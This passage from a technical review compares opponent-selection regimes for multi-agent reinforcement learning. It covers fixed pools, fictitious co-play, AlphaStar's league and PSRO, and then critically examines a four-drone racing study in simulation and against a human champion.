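$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_k\left[J(\pi, \pi_k)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_m\left[J(\pi, \mu_m)\right].$$

In an invented example, all outsiders keep right at a gate. A drone that always keeps left completes 95% of the race against its own checkpoints and 52% against the outsiders. A more careful drone first checks which side its opponent takes, which slows it down and causes some late swerves, and it completes 85% against either group. If a share $\lambda$ of opponents are outsiders, the drone that always keeps left averages $95 - 43\lambda$ percent, so it scores higher than the careful one when $\lambda$ is below 0.23. A small share of outsiders may therefore not change the learner's behavior, because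 always keeping left still gives the higher average. The same share of outsiders affects more races with four drones than with two. If each of the three opponents has a 20% chance of being an outsider, 49% of races include at least one.

A fixed pool can become stale. Once the learner wins nearly every match against the fixed opponents, prioritized sampling rarely selects them, and the learner again trains mostly against its own snapshots.

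A policy trained against a fixed pool can also overfit to it. Leenders and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO policy that won all 100 test matches against TMA, a scripted program from its training set that had won a 2024 competition. In 99 of these matches, the policy's workers rushed across the map and destroyed TMA's barracks and then its base at the same points in the game. The 100 matches followed only six distinct courses, so they provide much less evidence than 100 independent matches would. The same style of play lost 98 of 100 matches against RAISocketAI, a learned program not in the training set.

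Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure. The PPO policy won at least 96% of its matches against four other programs, all weaker, that it had not trained with. It won 55% against ObiBotKenobi, the second-strongest unfamiliar program, and only 61% against the outside policy in its own league, which it had been able to practise against throughout training.

That outside policy was a less useful opponent than it seems because it had learned on only one of the three training maps. On the other two, where half of the learner's training matches took place, it lost every test match, even to a nearly random program. A learner that always lost to it on the familiar map and always won elsewhere would have a win rate of 50%, so the sampling rule would treat the outside policy as an ideal, evenly matched opponent. A team that adds somebody else's policy to its pool should first check that the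 policy works under all the training conditions.

Factors other than the opponent pool also matter. Leenders and colleagues trained another agent with the same league, budget and basic network, but gave it commands such as "produce ranged units" and rewarded it for carrying them out. It won 34% of its matches against RAISocketAI and 97% against ObiBotKenobi. A well-chosen fixed command worked about as well as choosing commands to suit the opponent, so the benefit seems to come from having practised several styles. They trained each method only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

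### Fictitious co-play

Fixed pools can also help an agent cooperate with strangers. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which has two stages:

1. Train 32 partners separately, each by self-play with a different random start, and save 100 checkpoints of each.
2. Keep three checkpoints per partner: the untrained first one, the fully trained last one, and the one whose reward is closest to half that of the last. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent to cooperate with them.

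The pool includes partners from separate training runs, which tend to arrive at different conventions, so the new agent can't rely on a single one. It also includes early checkpoints, which make more mistakes, so the agent learns to cope with them. The training uses no human data.

Strouse and colleagues tested their agents in a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks fill a pot with onions, fetch dishes and serve soup. With unfamiliar human partners, the fictitious co-play agents scored higher than agents trained by self-play. This is encouraging for racing, where avoiding a collision with an unfamiliar drone is also a cooperative problem. But unlike the cooks, racing drones are also competing with each other.

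The method is still a standard baseline, for example in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). A clear weakness is that old checkpoints mainly make partners differ in skill rather than style, a distinction drawn in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). Other researchers have tried to increase differences in style by changing the partners' rewards or adding a term to their training objective.

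*PopGen* (2026) tested how agents cope with unusual partners by pairing them with specialist cooks they had not trained with. One specialist filled the pot and started it but never served. With this partner, a fictitious co-play agent served an average of 3.0 soups per episode, compared with 5.6 for a self-play agent and 8.1 for an agent trained by the study's own method for producing varied partners. Another specialist filled the pot but never started it. With this partner, the self-play agent fetched dishes 22 times per episode, but neither it nor the fictitious co-play agent served any soup. Both agents stuck to serving even when it was the only job their partner was already doing.

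If every run in a pool uses the same reward and algorithm, the pool may contain many skill levels and several conventions but still lack whole styles of play. For example, a half-trained cook is bad at everything, so it is no substitute for a cook who is good at one task and refuses the rest. For racing, this suggests adding drones with different rewards, such as a higher reward for blocking, rather than only adding more random seeds.

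### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league is the best-known population of agents that keep learning. *StarCraft II* players choose one of three "races" (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with different units. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. All 12 began as copies of networks trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded matches.

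| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Become the finished player | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find strategies that the whole league handles badly |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% past players from the whole league, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their past versions if it wins too rarely | Past players from the whole league |
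| Adds a frozen copy to the league | Every 2 billion steps | On winning over 70% of matches against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | On winning over 70% of matches against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
| Returns to the imitation network | Never | After each copy | With 25% probability after each copy |

Suppose a main exploiter discovers that an early attack with workers beats the main agents. Once it wins more than 70% of its matches, the league stores a frozen copy, and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network. The main agents meet the copy among their past opponents and learn to defend against it. The same attack then fails for the restarted exploiter, which has to look for a different strategy.

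The exploiters don't have to be good all-round players. A strategy that loses to any prepared opponent is still useful for training if the main agent isn't prepared for it. This is also why the exploiters restart from the imitation network. Restarting lets an exploiter develop a different strategy when it might otherwise keep refining the same one.

If a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its matches against a current main agent, it plays about half of its matches against older versions of the main agents, favoring those at its own level.

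Main agents must play a new exploiter often enough to learn to beat it, even when the league contains hundreds of other players. With 900 frozen players and uniform sampling, a single exploiter would appear in about 0.1% of matches, so losing to it would barely lower the main agent's overall win rate. The league can instead weight each opponent by the square of the main agent's loss rate. If the main agent beats 899 players 90% of the time but loses to the exploiter 90% of the time, the exploiter appears in about 8% of matches drawn this way. The main agent gets further practice from the 15% of matches set aside for forgotten opponents and past main exploiters.

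After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played on the game's public server under anonymous accounts. It reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these matches don't measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### What the exploiters contributed

To find out which parts of the league mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with Protoss against Protoss, starting with main agents only and then adding each type of exploiter. They rated the main agents by Elo against a fixed set of test agents. They also compared whole leagues by calculating the expected result when each league used the best mixture of its members, a measure they call relative population performance.

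| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The exploiters gave the main agents a clear but not overwhelming improvement of 284 rating points. A lead of this size corresponds to winning about 67% of direct matches. The usual rating formula would give 84%, but the paper's formula uses $e$ in place of 10.

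Two features of the comparison may overstate the benefit of exploiters. First, the test agents include 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and main agents that trained with league exploiters had probably already faced similar opponents. Second, Vinyals and colleagues limited these experiments to 10 billion steps. If that limit applied to each learner, the larger leagues used more experience in total, and a league without exploiters might have caught up if given the same total.

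The population measure rose more sharply, but it includes the exploiters' contribution as members of the league. The Elo column is more relevant to a team that deploys one main agent, because the team can't use an exploiter in a match instead.

A further experiment left out the exploiters and varied how the main agent's opponents were drawn.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
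|---|---|---|
| All past players, equally likely | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritized | 1273 | 70% |
| Current copy only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half current copy, half prioritized past players | 1540 | 71% |

Agents trained by pure self-play were nearly as strong as those trained with the mixture, but they often lost to some earlier version of themselves. Adding past players fixed this without reducing the rating. Training only against past players gave far weaker agents. Vinyals and colleagues explain that uniform sampling wastes many matches on opponents the learner already beats almost every time. The results suggest keeping a large share of matches against the learner's current copy, as OpenAI Five did, and using old opponents mainly to prevent forgetting.

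Human data had a bigger effect than either the exploiters or the sampling rule. Without human data, the main agents' rating was 149. It rose to 1020 when training started from the imitation network, to 1400 when the agents were also penalized for straying too far from that network, and to 1540 when they were rewarded for following strategies from human matches. Much of the variety in AlphaStar's league therefore came from human play. A team that trains racing drones without recordings of human pilots would need another source of variety, and can't assume that exploiters alone would provide it.

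During the full training run, the main exploiters gradually became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters had too little time to train, since each restarted about once a day while the main agents trained for 44 days without a restart. The main agents also improved against 17 human-inspired strategies that they had not trained against. This is better evidence of robustness because those opponents stayed the same.

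Exploiters may also fail because they search without direction. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that giving each exploiter a goal made it much better at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the whole league.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play, checkpoint self-play and AlphaStar's league are all versions of one scheme. Lanctot and colleagues call it policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" here is any method that finds an approximate best response, for example a full PPO training run. Each iteration has four steps:

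1. Let the policies in the population play each other, and record the average result of policy $i$ against policy $j$ as entry $U_{ij}$ of a payoff matrix.
2. Use a rule $M$ to turn this matrix into a mixture $\sigma = M(U)$, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy $\pi_{\text{new}} \in BR(\sigma)$ against opponents drawn from the mixture.
4. Freeze the new policy, add it to the population and start again.

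Rock-paper-scissors shows how the matrix helps. If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium mixture is a third of each. No new policy can beat this mixture, so the procedure stops with an exploitability of zero after training two policies. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.10 after ten rounds.

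This is double oracle, the version in which $\sigma$ is the equilibrium of the payoff matrix. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, it eventually reaches an equilibrium because each iteration either adds a new strategy or stops, but it may need an enormous number of strategies first. That fits the results of Rudolph and colleagues, whose PSRO agents remained almost completely exploitable in phantom tic-tac-toe.

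Other choices of mixture give the other training regimes:

| Regime | Mixture that the learner trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | Only the policies now in training |
| Fictitious play | All frozen policies with equal probability |
| Double oracle | The equilibrium of the payoff matrix |
| Fixed-pool league | Past checkpoints, plus a set share of outside policies that were in the population from the start |
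| AlphaStar main agent | Current main agents, plus frozen players weighted by how often they win |
| AlphaStar main exploiter | Mostly the current main agents |

Independent learning and fictitious play do not use the payoff matrix, so they need no matches to estimate it. AlphaStar uses win rates to choose opponents but does not compute an equilibrium for training. It trains several best responses at once, each against a different mixture of opponents, whereas the basic PSRO loop trains one per player and then freezes it. Vinyals and colleagues describe these separate mixtures as the main difference between the two methods.

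Double oracle produces a mixture of several policies, whereas a league produces a main agent that can play by itself. The theory doesn't guarantee anything about that single agent.

### A league on a smaller budget

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with much less hardware. Their system generated experience at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They limited the task to Zerg against Zerg on a single map, and first built a reduced league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

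This reduced league improved steadily but lost variety. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the other agents also used only a few types of unit. Part of the problem was that the exploiters trained too briefly between restarts. Giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per round. With shorter rounds, a restarted exploiter could not catch up with the main agent, which never stopped training, and the gap widened over time. The imitation network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each restart set an exploiter back further.

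Han and colleagues retrained the imitation network on six selections of human matches, each built around a particular unit or tactic. They started some exploiters from these specialist networks, so those exploiters had a distinct style from the beginning.

They also let exploiters continue training from earlier exploiters. At the end of a round, an exploiter continues from a stored predecessor that still wins between 20% and 50% of its matches against the main agent and that no other exploiter has continued. If several qualify, it uses the one closest to 50%. If none qualify, it returns to its initial network. Suppose three stored exploiters win 15%, 35% and 60% of their matches. The new one continues from the exploiter at 35%, which is slightly weaker than the main agent but still promising. The 60% exploiter needs no more training, since the main agent can already learn from playing it.

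In week-long tests, the league with the new exploiters was hardly stronger overall than the reduced AlphaStar league, but its main agents were noticeably stronger and its exploiters used a much wider range of units. Two changes outside the league also improved the main agent. Hand-written rules for a few basic counter-measures helped a little, and a penalty for moving too far from the agent's previous stored version helped more.

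The full run had one main agent and eight exploiters and lasted 57 days. The final agents won 35 of 36 matches against four strong human players, two of them Grandmasters, but each player faced the agents only a few times, and the agents could see more of the map at once than a human can. On the last day of training, the main agent won more than half of its matches against every stored opponent except a few of the newest exploiters. This is a good sign, because exploiters that never win reveal no weaknesses for the main agent to fix, but it also means that the finished agent still had weaknesses that other agents in the league had already found.

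### What a league costs

Most of the computation in these leagues goes into training opponents. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 learners were exploiters, and TStarBot-X used 64 of its 96 training GPUs for exploiters. A fixed pool avoids training opponents alongside the agent, but its members still have to be produced beforehand. In fictitious co-play, the 32 partners each needed a billion training steps before the final agent could start training.

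| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | MicroRTS league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learning at once | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Agents intended for use | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen players | Almost 900 created | 583 created | At most 9 kept |
| Simultaneous matches | 192,000 | 6,720 | 56 |
| Processors | 384 TPUs and 50,400 CPU cores | 144 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores | Not reported |
| Length of training | 44 days | 57 days | 240 million steps |

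These figures depend on the games as well as the training regimes. A *StarCraft II* match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of decisions, so AlphaStar would have needed a lot of computation with any choice of opponents. A fair test of a league would compare it with pure self-play or checkpoint self-play given the same total computation, including the exploiters' share.

Estimating the payoff matrix takes additional matches. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 matches. Han and colleagues played 100 matches between every pair in half of their stored agents, or about 4 million matches, compared with 25.7 million in all of training. Including all 583 agents would have taken about 17 million. The number grows faster in four-drone races, because each result depends on all four drones. Even a pool of 55 checkpoints allows 341,055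 different groups of four, which would take 34 million races at 100 per group.

To choose opponents, a league needs only the learner's win rate against each stored player, not the complete matrix. It can estimate these win rates from the learner's training matches, which AlphaStar supplements with evaluation matches. The MicroRTS league uses the learner's last 32 matches against each opponent. This gives a standard error of about nine percentage points when the win rate is near 50%, which is accurate enough for sampling. But the league can delete a snapshot based on as few as five matches, where the standard error is about 22 points, so it may sometimes discard an opponent that the learner still needs.

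## A four-drone racing test of the training regimes

The leagues described so far trained agents to play video games, where collisions cause no physical damage. In a 2026 preprint, Geles and colleagues trained racing drones under several of the same regimes, compared the resulting policies in simulation and raced one against a human champion. Their study is the most direct comparison of these regimes in physical control.

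Earlier autonomous racers mostly flew alone or against a single opponent. One from the same Zurich laboratory won 15 of 25 races against human champions, according to KIOS's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023). It led from start to finish in every race it completed, so it rarely had to deal with its rival. Leonard Bauersfeld, who worked on both systems, said in 2023 that the drone would crash if a rival bumped it. When four drones reach the same gate together, they can't avoid collisions through speed alone.

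### Five versions of one racer

Geles and colleagues trained five versions of the policy with PPO, giving each learner the same basic settings and the same amount of experience.

| Version | Opponents in training | How it observes them |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None | Not at all |
| Independent PPO | Three other drones learning in the same races | Through an attention encoder |
| Checkpoint self-play (the paper's "fictitious self-play") | Its own past checkpoints | Through an attention encoder |
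| League | Its own past checkpoints (75%) and a fixed pool (25%) | Through an attention encoder |
| League without the encoder | The same as the league | As a plain list of numbers |

The test does not include pure self-play, which is unfortunate because AlphaStar's main agents did best when half of their matches were against current copies of themselves. Races among current copies also give PPO more usable experience.

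The league's fixed pool holds 20 policies. Four are single-agent policies, which fly the fastest line and ignore rivals. The other 16 are snapshots taken at various stages as four drones trained together with independent PPO. These snapshots differ in skill and racing line, but they come from the same group of drones, so they probably share the same conventions. Fictitious co-play, by comparison, used 32 separate training runs to obtain different conventions.

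The paper leaves open whether the program draws each of the three opponents separately or fills all three places from the same source. At least one pool member appears in 58% of races if the draws are separate, but in only 25% if they are not. The most dangerous pool members are the single-agent policies. If every pool member is equally likely to be drawn, at least one of these policies appears in 12% to 14% of races either way.

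Each training iteration collects 250 time steps from each of 144 parallel races. After 5,500 iterations, the learner has 198 million steps of experience, or about 46 days of flight at 50 decisions per second. League training took about 27 hours on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, excluding the time to train the pool. If the pool's members trained on the same schedule, four independent networks and at least one single-agent network each needed as much experience as the league policy. Checkpoint self-play needed no pretrained pool, and it received no extra training to make up for the difference.

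### What the drones learn from

Each drone observes its own position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every rival. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. Its reward at each time step, with the paper's coefficients filled in, is

$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.005\,\lVert \omega_t \rVert - r_t^{\text{prox}} + 0.01\,\frac{N + 1 - \text{rank}_t}{N},$$

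where $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate in metres, $\omega_t$ the rotation rate and $N$ the number of drones. The term $r_t^{\text{prox}}$ penalizes flying within 20 cm of a rival:

$$r_t^{\text{prox}} = (0.01\,\lVert v_t \rVert + 1)\, e^{-7(d_{\text{opp}} - 0.1)/0.1} \quad \text{if } d_{\text{opp}} < 0.2.$$

Here $v_t$ is the drone's velocity and $d_{\text{opp}}$ the distance to the nearest rival. The simulator treats 10 cm as a collision.

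Under these formulas, a drone flying at the typical speed of 15 m/s receives a reward of roughly 0.3 per time step for progress. Flying first instead of last in a field of four adds only 0.0075, a fortieth as much. The task is therefore mostly to fly fast in a crowded space. Pasumarti and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded only gates and laps, and gave the leader twice the reward for passing a gate.

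The proximity penalty also has little effect until two drones are almost touching. At 15 m/s, it is 1.15 at the point of contact, about 0.28 at 12 cm and 0.03 at 15 cm.

A collision between drones normally ends the race for both. The penalty is 1 plus a term proportional to speed, or about 1.15 at 15 m/s if the coefficient is the same 0.01. But the main reason to avoid a crash is that the drone loses all the progress it would have made later. With the study's discount factor of 0.985, that progress is worth roughly $0.3/(1 - 0.985) = 20$ in the middle of a race.

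This incentive is strong in every regime where drones can collide, so it cannot by itself explain why the league policy crashed less than the independent learners. The choice of opponents determines which near-collisions the learner trains on.

In a random 10% of collisions between drones, the simulator applies the penalty but lets both drones keep flying. This gives policies some practice at recovering from light contact, which the 2023 drone could not do.

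In the first stage of training, the learner can neither see nor hit its opponents, the gates are twice their normal size, and most episodes begin partway along the track. Later, the learner can see and hit its opponents, the gates shrink to normal size, and the share of episodes that begin at the starting line rises from 5% to 95%. Checkpoints from the first stage have never had to avoid another drone, so checkpoint self-play may include a few opponents that ignore their rivals, as the single-agent policies do. However, these early checkpoints race poorly, and the sampling rule rarely selects them.

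The simulator includes the air that each drone pushes downwards, since a drone flying through another's downwash suddenly loses lift. It releases particles below each propeller with an initial speed of

$$v_i = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A}},$$

where $T$ is the thrust, $\rho$ the density of air and $A$ the area swept by the propeller. For these 220-gram drones, the formula gives about 7 m/s in a hover and 18 m/s at full thrust. The particles spread out and slow down, and the simulator uses the nearby ones to estimate the wind acting on each drone. Geles and colleagues call this only a coarse approximation.

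They tested the downwash model by having two drones fly in circles, with one drone half a metre above the other. When the lower drone's policy had trained with simulated downwash, the drone held its height better and sped up to leave the upper drone's wake. A policy trained without downwash tended to stay in the wake or drift behind. The drones flew at 2.5 m/s with a modified reward, so the experiment does not show how much the downwash model contributes to safety in a race.

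### Races among different policies

For the first large comparison, Geles and colleagues took four checkpoints of each version, drew 1,000 four-drone line-ups from these 20 policies, and flew every line-up 64 times from different starting positions. This test measures how well a policy races against a mix of policies from the different versions.

| Version | Average lap | Behind the single-agent policy after three laps | Race completion |
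|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | – | Lowest of these four; crashed in most races |
| League | 4.96 s | 0.09 s | Highest |
| Independent PPO | 5.02 s | 0.27 s | Better than single-agent, below checkpoint self-play |
| Checkpoint self-play | 5.06 s | 0.39 s | About 80% |

At 15 m/s, the league drone would finish a clean race less than 1.5 metres behind the single-agent drone, and the checkpoint self-play drone would finish about six metres behind. In the actual races, the single-agent policies won most often because they were fastest whenever they survived. The league policies rarely came last.

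The best evidence for the fixed pool is that the league policy was both faster than checkpoint self-play and more likely to finish. Flying more cautiously can usually make a policy safer, but it would have made the league policy slower. Perhaps the league policy gives way only where it needs to. All five versions have a recurrent network, which provides a form of short-term memory, so a policy could in principle detect that a rival is not yielding and leave it more room. The paper does not test this explanation. Timing each policy on an empty track would at least show whether checkpoint self-play loses its tenth of a second per lap by avoiding rivals or is slower even when flying alone.

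However, the test field resembles the league's own pool. About 40% of a league drone's test opponents are single-agent or independent PPO policies, the two kinds that fill the pool. If each race has four different policies, a league drone meets at least one single-agent rival in 53% of its test races. In training, it met such rivals in perhaps one race in eight, and drones trained by checkpoint self-play never met them. The paper describes some opponents as new to the policies, but does not identify which test policies, if any, were also in the pool.

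The result therefore shows that practice against particular kinds of opponent helps against those kinds. That is useful, and more impressive because the amount of practice was small. But the result is weaker evidence that training against varied opponents prepares a drone for kinds it has never met.

The 64,000 races measure the behaviour of these 20 policies very precisely, but they cannot show how much the results would change if the researchers trained everything again. The paper describes the four policies per version as checkpoints and reports no comparison of repeated training runs. If race completion varied between training runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, two runs of the same method would differ by ten points or more about 16% of the time, regardless of the number of test races.

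### Races among identical copies

Self-evaluation removes differences in speed and prevents a policy from appearing safe by leaving others to avoid collisions. It also exposes conventions that work only when partners have different roles.

The test is hard because the drones start one metre apart on an arc, all equally far from a gate 1.5 metres wide. Drones with identical policies fly at the same speed, so they tend to reach the gate together. This helps explain why four copies of the single-agent policy collided there 85% of the time.

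In races with four drones, the number used in training, independent PPO policies completed about 60% of the race, because copies of one policy cannot share complementary racing lines. Checkpoint self-play and the league both completed about 90%, so adding the fixed pool made no clear difference among four copies. The league did better than checkpoint self-play only in races with more drones. Even so, its completion fell to 56%, or about 12 of the 21 gates, when eight drones raced from a starting line seven metres wide.

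Geles and colleagues suggest that checkpoint self-play did worse in these larger fields because its training included little of the risky flying of single-agent policies. This explanation is plausible because a crowded gate produces the same kind of sudden conflict as a drone that cannot perceive its rivals. But it is untested, since no single-agent policy took part in these races and the study did not train a league without single-agent members.

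The study's headline result also comes from self-evaluation. According to the abstract, league training reduces collision rates by 50% compared with single-agent policies. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the crash rates were 23.30% for league training and 77.99% for single-agent policies. That is a reduction of 70%, or 55 percentage points, which is larger than the abstract's figure.

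The average includes solo flights, in which no drone can hit a rival. If neither policy ever crashed alone, the averages for two to eight drones would be about 27% and 89%. The single-agent policy is a weak baseline because it cannot see the drones it must avoid. A comparison with checkpoint self-play would better measure the value of the pool, but the text includes no crash rate for it. A policy that crashes in almost one flight in four is still far from safe by the standards of most robots that work near people.

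### Races against a champion

For the physical races, the team flew the league policy on a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion, who knew the track and had two hours of practice before the recorded flights. All pilots used the same type of drone. The race counts below are inferred from the published flight counts.

| Field | Races | League policy: flights and completion | Schaepper: flights and completion |
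|---|---|---|---|
| Time trials | – | 13 flights, 100% | 10 flights, 100% |
| Two league drones | 3 | 6 flights, 100% | – |
| Three league drones | 3 | 9 flights, 100% | – |
| Four league drones | 3 | 12 flights, 90.87% | – |
| One league drone and Schaepper | 5 | 5 flights, 100% | 5 flights, 53.33% |
| Three league drones and Schaepper | 4 | 12 flights, 91.67% | 4 flights, 58.33% |

The published table lists no other training regime, so any claim that the league is safer than checkpoint self-play or independent PPO depends on simulation results. The races without Schaepper were self-evaluation with physical drones, and he was the only unfamiliar opponent the league policy faced in real flight.

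In the four-drone races without Schaepper, the drones made twelve flights of 21 gates each, or 252 gates in total. They passed 90.87% of these, which is 229, and missed 23. A single drone can miss at most 21, so at least two crashed. In one of the races with Schaepper, two league drones collided and he finished second. At least two of the seven four-drone races therefore included a crash by a league drone. This agrees well with the completion rate of about 90% in simulation, though seven races are a small sample.

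A collision can also leave completion unaffected. In one of the five duels, the league drone and Schaepper's drone touched in mid-air, yet the league policy's completion was 100% in all five. The league drone evidently flew on, which the 2023 system probably could not have done. This was the only contact with Schaepper in nine races, which is compatible with a true contact rate anywhere from under 1% to 48%.

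Schaepper missed 49 gates in the duels and 35 in the larger races, so he crashed in at least three of the five duels and two of the four other races. His flying ability does not explain these results, since Geles and colleagues report that his best three laps from a flying start took 15.69 s, compared with 15.62 s for the policy. From a standing start, the policy's best first lap was 1.09 s faster than his, and its best complete race was 1.04 s faster. Nearly all of its advantage came from the start, where the autonomous drones hovered and Schaepper took off from a podium.

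He therefore spent most of the racing behind. He told the researchers that a pilot who falls behind early has to take more risks, and his times fit this account. His best first lap in a duel was 6.06 s, over half a second faster than in his time trials. The researchers conclude that people take more risks under competitive pressure while the policy keeps its safety margins. But the policy was rarely under the same pressure, since it was usually ahead and had little need to avoid a drone behind it. Starting Schaepper a second early would have been a much better test of whether the policy is safe around a person, because it would have had to catch and pass him.

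The pilots also had different information. Schaepper saw the view from his drone's forward camera. The policy received the position and velocity of every drone, including those behind it, from a motion-capture system with 42 cameras. Drones can race at these speeds using onboard sensing. MonoRace, described in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, won a 2025 competition with a single forward camera and no motion capture. But a forward camera cannot show a rival alongside or behind, so a league policy that relied on such a camera would have a harder task than the policy in this study.

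To see how the policy judges danger, Geles and colleagues took one physical overtaking manoeuvre and computed what its critic would predict if the drone were in other positions. The predictions were low near other drones and in the space they were about to fly into, which suggests that the policy learned to anticipate collisions. However, the critic receives each rival's velocity as an input, so this requires only simple extrapolation. The result also provides no evidence that league training produced the anticipation, because there was no matching analysis of a checkpoint self-play policy.

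### How much the opponents explain

The design of the network made at least as much difference as the training regime. Each rival reaches the policy as six numbers, three for relative position and three for relative velocity. The attention encoder converts the numbers for rival $j$ into two vectors, a key $k_j$ and a content vector $u_j$. In standard attention, it then compares each key with a learned query $q$ and averages the contents:

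$$z = \sum_j w_j u_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m}}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m}}},$$

where $m$ is the length of the key. The result has the same size for one rival or seven, and listing the rivals in a different order does not change it. One query might learn to give most weight to the nearest drone ahead, and another to a drone approaching from the side.

The version without the encoder receives a list of 60 numbers, enough to describe ten rivals. In a four-drone race, 42 of them are zero. This policy trained against the same league, but it hit gates more often than it hit rivals. Geles and colleagues report that it did worse than the single-agent baseline, so a good set of opponents evidently does not help a network that cannot use its observations.

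The paper calls the attention encoder essential, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The encoder was compared with a plain list of rivals in arbitrary order, which is a weak alternative. Sorting the rivals by distance would have been a simple improvement and might have closed much of the gap. The study also removed the encoder only from the league, so it is unclear whether the regimes would rank the same with another network.

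The reward is the second factor whose effect needs to be separated from that of the opponents. The policy learned safety partly from its reward, which penalizes close approaches and crashes. A crash also cuts off future reward. On the study's project page, the University of Zurich team nevertheless concludes that the path to coexistence lies "not in isolated safety constraints" but in the demands of interaction.

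Geles and colleagues varied the reward coefficient $\lambda_4$, which controls how much the proximity and collision penalties grow with speed. They trained league policies with values of 0, 0.01 (the value in the formula above), 0.1 and 1. In four-drone self-evaluation, higher values made the policies safer and only slightly slower. Completion ranged from roughly 80% to 95%, while lap times stayed within about 0.04 s of each other.

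Setting $\lambda_4$ to zero leaves the constant parts of the penalties in place, so the experiment does not test how a league policy would behave without any explicit penalty for danger. The researchers also did not vary $\lambda_4$ for the other regimes. A higher value might make checkpoint self-play as safe as the league, but probably not as fast, since checkpoint self-play was already slower in the mixed races.

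All training and testing took place on one track. Each policy observes its own position, so it could learn what to do at each gate instead of a general way of avoiding rivals. KIOS reported that the 2023 drone worked only on the course it had trained on. A policy that has learned to give way before gate 1 of this track may not do so at a similar gate elsewhere.

Finally, none of the opponents deliberately tried to disrupt the league policy. The single-agent policies are dangerous because they cannot see their rivals, which also means they cannot target them. Schaepper was trying to win, so he had to finish the race himself. The study did not train any drone to find a weakness in the league policy or to force it into a gate.

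### Experiments that would separate the causes

More simulation would be enough to answer most of these questions. Once the pool exists, five repetitions of league training at 27 hours each would take less than six days on one graphics card.

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Do the differences exceed ordinary variation between runs? | Train every regime at least five times and compare the averages of the runs |
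| Which members of the pool matter? | Train one league with only single-agent outsiders and another with only independent PPO outsiders |
| Does the pool help because of its different styles, or would any additional policies do? | Replace the 20 outsiders with checkpoints from separate self-play runs |
| Is the pool worth its cost? | Give checkpoint self-play and a well-tuned pure self-play policy the computation that went into the pool |
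| How much safety comes from the reward? | Vary the penalties under every regime, including a version with no proximity penalty |
| Do the policies depend on the track? | Test them on new tracks after training on many |

Physical tests of the other regimes would be expensive. Suppose that 90% of flights finish under one regime and 80% under another. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 200 flights (50 four-drone races) per regime and involve about 60 crashes in total. Collisions usually bring down two drones, so the flights are not independent and the test would actually need more than 200 per regime. A smaller set of races could still check whether each regime's failures in simulation also appear in the air, for example whether copies of an independent PPO policy collide at the same gates.

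The most informative additional test would be to leave one kind of opponent out of the league and then race the trained policy against it. If a policy trained in a league without single-agent policies still avoids them better than one trained by checkpoint self-play, then training against a varied pool helps with unfamiliar opponents in general. If the advantage disappears, the policy has mainly learned to handle the opponents in its pool, and a team would need to know in advance which opponents its drone will meet.

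## Evidence from other robots and vehicles

The four-drone study used one track and one reward function, so its ranking of the regimes may not carry over to other tasks. Experiments with drone volleyball and drone interception partly test this, because they keep the task fixed and vary the opponents. Most other robotics projects train against past or fixed opponents without testing an alternative, so their results show that a regime can work but not that it works better than another.

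### Drone volleyball

*VolleyBots* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four training regimes in simulated drone volleyball. Each drone carries a racket with a 20 cm radius and hits a 5-gram ball over a net. In one-a-side matches, a drone has one hit to return the ball. In three-a-side matches, a team has up to three hits, as in the human game.

The four regimes were pure self-play, checkpoint self-play (which the paper calls fictitious self-play) and two versions of PSRO. One version used an even mixture of the population as the opponent, and the other used the equilibrium mixture. Xu and colleagues report exploitability as the number of percentage points by which an exploiter's win rate exceeds 50%. The table gives the exploiter's full win rate, which is their figure plus 50 points, and each method's average win rate against the other three.

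| Regime | One-a-side: exploiter wins | Average win rate | Elo | Three-a-side: exploiter wins | Average win rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
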